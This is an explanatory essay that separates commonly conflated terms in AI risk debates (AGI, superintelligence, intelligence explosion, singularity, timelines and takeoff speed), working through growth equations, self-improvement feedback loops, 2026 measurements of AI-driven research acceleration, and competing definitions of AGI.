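# Conceptual conflations in AI risk debates and what separating them changes

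## What is being confused with what, and when does it matter?

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are mostly about machines that nobody has built yet, or whose existence is disputed. People in these debates share a few terms (artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, intelligence explosion, singularity, timeline, takeoff) and often use two of them as if they meant the same thing. Someone *conflates* two distinct concepts by treating them as one, or by moving from one to the other without stating the premise that links them.

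Careless reading explains only part of the confusion, because writers also use the terms inconsistently. AISafety.info, a website of introductions to the field, warns that different people have used "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "hard takeoff" with meanings that overlap and sometimes shift. Some of this looseness is harmless, but some of it changes what people take a survey to have found, what a contract requires or what an argument proves.

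### The vocabulary

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does one thing. People who accept this definition still disagree about which tasks count, which humans set the standard and how much the machine may cost to run. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the bar at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because today's systems already beat people at many things.

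*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in most or all fields. A program that no human can beat at Go does not qualify, because it excels only at Go. Under Genewein and colleagues' much stricter definition, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so perhaps ten times faster. On their definitions, the gap between AGI and superintelligence is roughly the gap between one ordinary person and an entire research field.

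An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that each round of improvement speeds up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. The term refers to a process rather than a level of ability, so the loop could in principle start before any system counts as AGI. It could also stall well short of superintelligence, because running experiments and building chip factories take time and money even when machines do all the thinking.

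*Singularity* has several senses: accelerating change, a point past which prediction fails, an intelligence explosion, and, in mathematics, growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Only the mathematical sense has a precise definition. According to AISafety.info, AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, no longer use the word much.

A *timeline* is a forecast of the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. Someone with "short timelines" expects the milestone soon. Speakers tend to leave out the milestone, but "my timeline is 2035" means little without it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages that a forecaster might have in mind: capability, when a system can do something; deployment, when people widely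 use it to do that thing; and transformation, when the economy or society measurably changes. Their example is a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045, and both predictions may be right.

*Takeoff speed* is how long AI takes to get from one stated level of capability to a much higher one, usually from about human level to far beyond it, regardless of when that rise begins. It is also separate from *continuity*, which is whether capability rises in small steps or large jumps, because a rise made of small steps can still be very quick.

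### Three kinds of conflation

Sometimes one word covers several things, and *AGI* is the worst case. An engineer says "we already have AGI", meaning a chatbot that will attempt any question, and a colleague answers "AGI is ten years away", meaning a machine that could run a company by itself. They may agree about what every existing machine can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) starts from the problem that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition used.

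The AI policy researcher Helen Toner offers a good explanation of why differing definitions of AGI did little damage for so long. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. While every real system was far from the cloud, people could refer to AGI loosely and still be understood well enough. It also seemed possible that AI would improve evenly across tasks, in which case systems would meet all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI shows *jaggedness*, outperforming experts at some tasks and failing at others that people find easy. The best systems have therefore met some definitions of AGI while falling well short of others. Toner points to serious people who announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

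The reverse also happens, when several words are used for one thing. A headline might read "Superintelligence by 2030, lab chief predicts" above an article in which the lab chief predicted AGI. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes the academic literature for often treating AGI, superintelligence and "ultraintelligence" as interchangeable. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence. Musser separates the two by treating generality and level of intelligence as independent dimensions, so that a pocket calculator counts as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but not very good.

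The remaining kind of conflation is a skipped inference, as in "AGI by 2030, so superintelligence by 2030." A person can say this while knowing that the two terms differ. The argument leaves out a premise about takeoff speed, that AGI will lead to superintelligence in whatever time is left before 2030. Genewein and colleagues treat this premise as an open question. AI that speeds up AI research could produce growth faster than exponential, but growth could also slow because of shortages of energy, hardware or data, or because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. They do not think anyone can reliably forecast the outcome today.

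A milder case comes from the January 2025 launch of Stargate, an American data-centre project. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, as saying there that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that artificial superintelligence would come "after that". Son kept the two apart and gave no date for superintelligence, so strictly he drew no false conclusion. But he also didn't say how long after AGI it would come, and a listener who took "very, very soon" to cover both would be assuming that the gap is short.

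Different kinds of conflation need different fixes. A definition is enough to clear up a confusion of words, but a skipped inference needs an argument for the missing premise.

### How to read a forecast

Conflations are easy to miss in AI forecasts, which are usually stated as probabilities. A hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 50 percent by 2040 and 80 percent by 2070.

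The *median* date of 2040 means that the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. It does not mean that AGI "will arrive in 2040", and 2040 need not be the most likely single year. The forecaster puts a 60 percent probability on AGI arriving in the *range* from 2030 to 2070, 20 percent on it arriving earlier, and 20 percent on it arriving later or never.

A second forecaster might have the same median of 2040 but give only a 5 percent chance of AGI by 2030. A newspaper that printed only medians would report that the two forecasters agree. But the first considers AGI by 2030 four times as likely as the second does, which matters to a government deciding whether to prepare for it this decade. Genewein and colleagues make a related point about explosive growth, where small differences in the growth rate compound quickly and the margins of uncertainty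 become so wide that a median may be of little use for decisions. A survey median hides even more, because it leaves out both the differences between people's forecasts and each person's own uncertainty.

A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given that another happens. Suppose the first forecaster also thinks that, if AGI arrives by 2030, there is a 25 percent chance that superintelligence arrives by 2030 as well. Superintelligence, as defined above, cannot come before AGI, so the two figures multiply:

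chance of superintelligence by 2030 = 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5 percent.

Anyone who says "AGI by 2030, so superintelligence by 2030" assumes that superintelligence is certain to arrive by 2030 if AGI does. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by then and superintelligence a 5 percent chance, a person making this assumption will misreport the forecast for superintelligence as 20 percent.

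The conditional figure alone gives no information about dates. Someone can believe that superintelligence would almost certainly follow AGI within a year and still doubt that AGI will come this century. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask more conditional questions because knowing only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening gives an official very little idea whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance.

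### When a conflation does harm

A conflation has done harm if separating the terms changes a number, a legal duty or a conclusion. It did harm in the invented forecast, where separating them lowered the figure from 20 percent to 5. The change must also be large enough to give someone reason to act differently, which would not be the case if a median moved from 2040 to 2041 while the range still ran from 2030 to 2070.

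In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point at which every occupation could be automated, was 2116. A journalist could call either one "the experts' date for AGI", though they are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues, who report both figures, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked only when machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone used them for it, so even a report that carefully separates capability from deployment can confuse the two. Some of the gap between the dates may also be a *wording effect*, a change in answers caused by how a question is put, rather than a difference in what researchers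 believe about the future.

The clearest example involving a legal duty is the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest outside investor. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the agreement from 2019. For years, the arrival of AGI would have ended Microsoft's valuable commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that act largely on their own and outperform people at most economically valuable work. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the contract instead defined it as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system might meet the charter's definition years before it could earn that much, or a fairly narrow product might earn that much without meeting it, so whether Microsoft kept its rights would depend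 on which definition applied.

The two companies then limited how much depended on the term "AGI". Under the terms published in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first, while its rights to models and products would last through 2032 regardless. In April 2026 the companies stopped tying the payments to AGI as well. Under OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, the payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

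A little over four months later, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI could have led the panel to review the claim and, if the panel agreed, ended the payments. In September 2026 a declaration would have had no effect on the payments, so the term's meaning no longer mattered to that contract, although it was still as vague as before.

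Conclusions are harder to check than contracts because people rarely write down every premise. Some evidence comes from exercises run in 2024, in which participants recommended policies for a world with AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that the recommendations varied dramatically with how participants defined AGI and how much time they believed they had. Because both factors varied, we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the definition alone. Still, the exercises suggest that people who debate "what to do about AGI" may be giving sensible answers to different questions.

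Some conflations that look glaring are harmless by this test, at least in law. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (Thorne, 2026) explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. A government document can now call a spam filter "Super Intelligence", though it is nowhere near what researchers mean by superintelligence. But an agency's duties regarding the filter don't change as long as the definition stays the same.

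In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) argues that swapping one term for the other distorts how people understand these systems and misdirects public concern. Sinha wrote the piece the day before the order, after Trump had made the swap in a speech at the United Nations. Pollsters can check this claim by comparing the answers of people who read "superintelligence" with those of people who read "AI". If the answers differ, the change of name has affected poll results, even where every legal duty stays the same.

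## Is an intelligence explosion the same thing as a singularity?

An intelligence explosion is the same thing as a singularity only if the speaker defines it that way. People also use "singularity" for other things, and the writers who made these ideas famous had already begun to mix them.

### One word for several ideas

The term "singularity" is older than the argument for an intelligence explosion. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge quotes the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and thinks von Neumann meant ordinary progress rather than superhuman minds.

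The intelligence explosion argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine before the twentieth century ended. His reasoning doesn't require technology in general to accelerate or capability to become infinite.

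Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the term "singularity" with Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and called its arrival a singularity because it would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". That is a claim about the limits of forecasting, but he also expected the new minds to create still cleverer ones on ever shorter time scales, which is Good's explosion. He describes the "essence of the Singularity" as superhumanity in one passage and as "intellectual runaway" later in the same essay. Superhuman intelligence could arrive without a runaway. Vinge's list of routes to it includes biology and closer links between people and computers, and one biologically enhanced mind would be superhuman even if no machine had ever improved itself.

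The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the word to a much wider public, with yet another emphasis. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) names Kurzweil as an advocate of "accelerating change", the view that technology speeds up because it feeds on itself. In its strong form, this view holds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. An exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

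Yudkowsky distinguishes this school from two others, Vinge's "event horizon" and Good's intelligence explosion, and places himself in Good's. He was annoyed to find all three "mashed up into Singularity paste". Their modest claims support one another. Technology can be speeding up, minds smarter than ours can make the future very strange, and such minds can improve themselves. But the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the strong form of Vinge's view, which holds that the future after that arrival is unpredictable. It also contradicts the strong form of Good's, which holds that machine researchers would push progress far above the old curve.

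The philosopher David Chalmers deliberately uses the two terms as synonyms. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) lists a loose sense of "singularity" (ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences), a strict sense (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a core sense (Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite). He then keeps to the core sense. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he gives a single definition for "a singularity (or an intelligence explosion)". Readers can safely swap the terms in Chalmers, but they will misread Vinge or Kurzweil if they do the same there.

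The dates that Chalmers collects show how easily these ideas are conflated. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky (in 1996) a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. A list of "predicted dates of the singularity" would include all four, although Kurzweil's date is only for human-level AI.

### What Chalmers's argument needs

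Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. He argues from three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every step is conditional on nothing (a disaster, a loss of interest, deliberate prevention) stopping intelligent systems from using their ability to build others.

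The conclusion contains no infinity and doesn't imply that the future is unpredictable. It does depend heavily on the last premise, and Good's observation that each machine can design a better one is not enough to establish that premise. If the first machine's successor is 10 percent more capable, the next is 5 percent more capable than that, and each gain continues to be half the previous one, then every machine designs a better machine, but capability levels off about 21 percent above where it began. An explosion needs gains that don't shrink too quickly. Whether that happens depends on how difficult AI research is and can't be settled by definition.

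### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

A simple equation separates the mathematical singularity from ordinary fast growth. Let I be the level of AI capability, and suppose that its rate of increase depends on the level already reached:

dI/dt = k × I^p

Here dI/dt is the increase in capability per year, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly present capability contributes to further progress. If k = 0.1 per year and I starts at 1, capability at first rises by 10 percent a year whatever the value of p.

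With p = 1, the solution is I = e^(0.1t), which is exponential growth. Each doubling takes ln 2 ÷ 0.1, or 6.9 years, at any level of capability. Capability eventually passes every level but is finite on every date.

With p = 2, doubling capability quadruples the rate of increase. Rearranging gives dI/I² = 0.1 dt, and adding up both sides from the start gives 1 − 1/I = 0.1t, so

I = 1 / (1 − 0.1t)

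Capability reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5 years and 8 after 8.75 years. The first doubling takes 5 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 10 years. At t = 10 the formula divides by zero, and the graph has a vertical *asymptote*, a line it approaches but never reaches. Mathematicians call this kind of point a singularity.

Any p above 1 produces such a date. With these starting values, it comes after 1 ÷ (0.1 × (p − 1)) years, which is 100 years for p = 1.1. When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 0.5, the first takes 8.3 years and the second 11.7. The p = 2 curve is predictable right up to year ten, so a mathematical singularity need not be a singularity in Vinge's sense.

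This equation offers nothing between steady doubling and infinity at a finite date, which makes it tempting to infer a singularity from any growth that beats an exponential. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that the inference fails. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers equations of other forms, such as

dI/dt = k × I × ln I

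This case keeps k at 0.1 but starts at I = 2, because ln 1 is zero and capability would not grow from I = 1. The logarithm of capability grows exponentially, so capability grows as an exponential of an exponential. The nth doubling takes 10 × ln((n + 1)/n) years. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the times don't shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

| | p = 1 | p = 2 | I × ln I |
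|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.9 years | 5 years | 6.9 years |
| Second | 6.9 years | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Third | 6.9 years | 1.25 years | 2.9 years |
| Fourth | 6.9 years | 0.63 years | 2.2 years |
| First thousand together | 6,931 years | just under 10 years | 69 years |
| All of them together | no limit | 10 years | no limit |

Ord gives an example closer to what an AI company might observe. Some measure of intelligence rises by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would outgrow every exponential but remain finite on every date. Someone who knew only the first equation would nevertheless conclude that a singularity was coming.

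These curves are hard to tell apart early on. After two years the p = 1 curve is at 1.22 and the p = 2 curve is at 1.25, and the noise in any real measure of AI capability would be larger than that difference. By year nine they are at 2.5 and 10. Ord concludes more generally that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

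He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The model must stop matching reality before it reaches the asymptote. The p = 2 curve could still be the best available description of a long stretch of progress before it fails.

### How short can the loop get?

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous. In practice, capability rises in steps, because a developer trains a model, uses it to help design the next, and then trains that one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*, and it determines whether a singularity is possible.

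If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite, however large the gains per round. Singular growth requires the generation time to approach zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink quickly enough, since they add up to 2 years, but rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, and their total grows without limit.

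In 1985, the researcher Ray Solomonoff described a case that qualifies as a singularity. Suppose computing speed doubles after two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. They now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers calls this a *speed explosion* and points out that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since the programs might get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse.

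Ord's theorem also requires that the gains add up without limit, but this condition is easy to meet, because adding the same fixed amount each round is enough once the rounds shorten fast enough. If they don't, even huge gains per round cannot produce a singularity. Capability can still grow extremely fast without one. If it doubled every round and no round could take less than a week, there would be no singularity, but a year of weekly rounds would multiply capability by about 4.5 quadrillion.

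Whether loops that short are possible depends on what the AI is improving. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and other software. Training a new leading model takes about three months, although fine-tuning an existing one takes much less.
- In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Factories then need many months to adopt the new technology and turn out a stock of better chips.
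- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories themselves. A new factory takes years.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the loops in that order, with the earlier ones still running when the later ones begin. Software alone might be enough for an explosion. If it isn't, software and chip technology together might be, or all three loops. An explosion that needs the later loops would probably be less sudden, because those loops have longer lags.

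A loop keeps accelerating only if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. Otherwise automation speeds up progress at first, and then the pace falls back. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent for software with chip technology, and 90 percent for all three. The software figure rests on an estimate that doubling the cognitive input yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If input means all research effort to date, and effort grows in proportion to the AI's efficiency, the central estimate gives p of about 1.17 in the equation above, with a range from −0.5 to 1.7. At the low end progress slows down, while at the high end it would reach infinity at a finite date if the loop could shorten without limit. So even researchers who take the explosion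 seriously can't yet say which side of p = 1 the software loop is on.

They are confident that there are limits, though very high ones. They estimate that software could multiply *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better software) by about 10^13 before it ran into physical limits, chip technology by a further 10^6, and chip production on Earth by a further 10^5.

### Each without the other

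An explosion that levels off is therefore the normal case in this literature. In Ord's sketch of how it might go, capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling, which might come from the hardware, the training data or the type of algorithm, and need not be near the limits of intelligence. This would still be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, though the curve never has a vertical asymptote. How long the steep part lasts is a question of takeoff speed.

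Acceleration has already happened more than once without self-improving AI. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size. This is the p = 2 equation with people in place of machines, and its solution reaches infinity at a finite date. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, so the population no longer follows that curve. More recently, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability from 2024. The timing matches the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Coding agents were still too weak in 2024 to be a likely cause, so the acceleration seems to have come from human researchers finding a better method.

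A measure can even go to infinity without an explosion. Engineers often rate a system by its mean time between failures. If an AI system's success rate on some set of tasks climbs from 99 percent to 100, its mean time between failures becomes infinite, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord applies the point to the *time horizon* published by the evaluation organisation METR, a popular measure of AI progress based on the length of the tasks models can complete. The time horizon could become infinite while the system still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

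For some purposes the distinction hardly matters. Showing that a singularity is unlikely, for example, does very little to show that self-improving AI is safe. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview, Ord says that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. In his paper, he nevertheless warns that AI that only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress every year and bring many of the same dangers.

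### What the measurements of 2026 can tell us

By late 2026 the argument rested on empirical evidence as well as equations. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the strongest public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

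METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate was that an index combining many tests was growing 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

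If METR is right about the cause, AI is already improving AI. An intelligence explosion in the narrower sense also requires each round of improvement to speed up the next, so a single doubling of the pace followed by steady progress would not qualify. Davidson and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include very fast progress from automation even if it doesn't accelerate further. They decline to set a threshold for how fast progress must be, so it is unclear whether twice the old pace would count.

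Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the doubling implies a much larger increase in the productivity of research labor. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on computing power as well as on better methods, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must have become about four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to contribute more and more just to hold the doubled pace. Cotra's final estimate, which is very uncertain, is a tenfold boost to labor, close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic's staff informally report. If the acceleration also compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence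 within a year, but whether it compounds is in dispute.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic reading, in which Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If self-improvement had added a second doubling to the first, one might expect the industry to be moving at four times its original pace, but it is not. METR's own view is partly compatible with this reading, since it thinks causes other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its case that AI is now the main cause rests on redacted evidence, so outsiders can't settle the matter. They can, however, watch whether the pace stays near twice the old one, as it should after a one-off gain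 from a new training method, or rises further, as it should if self-improvement is compounding.

The second set of measurements comes from OpenAI, which published the *pretraining loss* of its models in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models tested on text from OpenAI's own code in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, also published by METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

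A sevenfold change is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than a twofold one, even though it looks more explosive. METR fitted two straight lines to the data, which can describe a single change of pace but can't show whether the new pace is itself increasing. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a plausible ordinary explanation for the break, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research more or less at once. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, without insisting that it is true.

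The choice of measure matters here too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. The Swedish news site Techkoll (2026) reports that METR has since looked into why OpenAI's loss data break from the earlier trend while two broader indices of capability do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Anyone who treated the loss curve as a measure of intelligence would see a sharp bend that the broader indices don't show.

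Both sets of figures suggest that AI progress has accelerated, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that AI is a cause. None of this evidence shows that the gains compound. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, similarly argues that laboratory gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration, and that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next generation arrive sooner. The difference between a one-off speed-up and an explosion also matters for proposals to ban self-improving AI, because a rule against AI that helps build AI would cover both.

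None of these figures is evidence for or against a singularity in the mathematical sense, because they measure how much models improved and not how long each round of improvement took. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report these generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If a company's models improved twice as fast but every training run still took three months, its future would be very different from that of a company whose training runs kept getting shorter.

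## Is AGI the same thing as superintelligence?

Most people who define both AGI and superintelligence mean different things by them, but how much the two differ depends on the definitions used. The strictest definitions of AGI come close to the least demanding definitions of superintelligence, while the loosest definitions of AGI already fit commercially available software.

### What each definition of AGI measures

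OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work done largely without human help, so a system that passed every exam would still not qualify if employers couldn't give it people's jobs. Toner notes that OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". That description doesn't mention jobs and could also serve as a definition of superintelligence.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, defines levels of AI by how well a system performs and how broad a range of tasks it can do. According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, "competent AGI" matches the median skilled human at a wide range of non-physical tasks, "expert AGI" matches the 90th percentile, and superintelligence beats everyone. The tasks must include planning and judging one's own work. The paper puts autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under a person's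 full control to an agent that acts by itself, because people may choose to use even a very capable system as a tool.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of puzzles, defines AGI as a system that can efficiently pick up skills its training data did not cover. By this standard, a program gets credit for working out an unfamiliar game in a few minutes, but not for having memorized a million chess games.

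*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by cognitive ability, as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts the tests that psychologists use on people and divides intelligence into ten domains worth 10 points each. A total of 100 percent counts as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
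| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Just over half of the points GPT-5 missed (22 of 43) were in the three kinds of memory. The total score can obscure such a gap, since a system with full marks in nine domains and no ability to retain anything new would still score 90 percent. An employer would have to teach it the same job every day.

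The scale also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that proves famous theorems can't score higher. Hendrycks and colleagues set this limit deliberately, because they wanted to measure human-level AI rather than a superhuman combination of everyone's skills. Their score therefore can't show how far a system is from superintelligence, or whether it has reached it.

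### Where superintelligence begins

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom describes three forms. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster, so it might do a physicist's life's work in a week. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, so it might have an idea that no physicist would reach, however long they worked.

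Other writers set different thresholds for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, first defines an AI that can match the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Todd reports that its later stage, "artificial superintelligence", must lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. If the median professional scores 100 on some scale and the best human scores 150, this superintelligence must score 250, while 151 would be enough for the top of DeepMind's ladder. Genewein and colleagues set a far higher bar than either, comparing a superintelligence with tens of thousands of coordinated experts.

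AGI and superintelligence may be nearly the same under one pair of definitions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. If that includes the capabilities of the greatest scientists, such a system would be just below DeepMind's own threshold for superintelligence. The gap is much larger for someone who calls a 2026 chatbot AGI and reserves "superintelligence" for a machine that outperforms a whole research field.

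### Why the definitions came apart

GPT-5's scores fit Toner's explanation that definitions of AGI diverged because AI abilities are jagged, or uneven. The model got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, whereas a person can't learn mathematics without remembering it.

Toner accepts that many useful words are vague, such as love, life, justice and freedom. She thinks a vague word works as long as the listener can tell roughly what the speaker means. That is no longer true of "AGI". One person may use it for OpenAI's o3 model with a set of tools, another for AI that could run civilization without humans, and a third for a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included. All three can debate whether AGI is dangerous without noticing that they mean different things. Toner doesn't mind the vagueness of "AGI-pilled", slang for someone who expects AI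 to become very powerful very soon, because it doesn't matter exactly where that person draws the line.

She recommends naming a specific milestone, such as the full automation of AI research, when predicting that AI will change the world abruptly. She thinks "superintelligence" still works for AI that is simply far more capable than today's, because current systems are a long way from it. The term may not stay useful for long, because its definitions vary at least as much as those of AGI, and AI already surpasses the best humans in parts of mathematics. If progress remains uneven, systems will meet the least demanding definitions of superintelligence long before the strictest, and the same arguments will start again.

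### Testing the definitions on the AI of late 2026

By September 2026, AI had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, also judged that the leading models could reliably do weeks of human work with proper guidance. A month later, Epoch AI published a test in which two strong models failed to match a single recent idea from human researchers.

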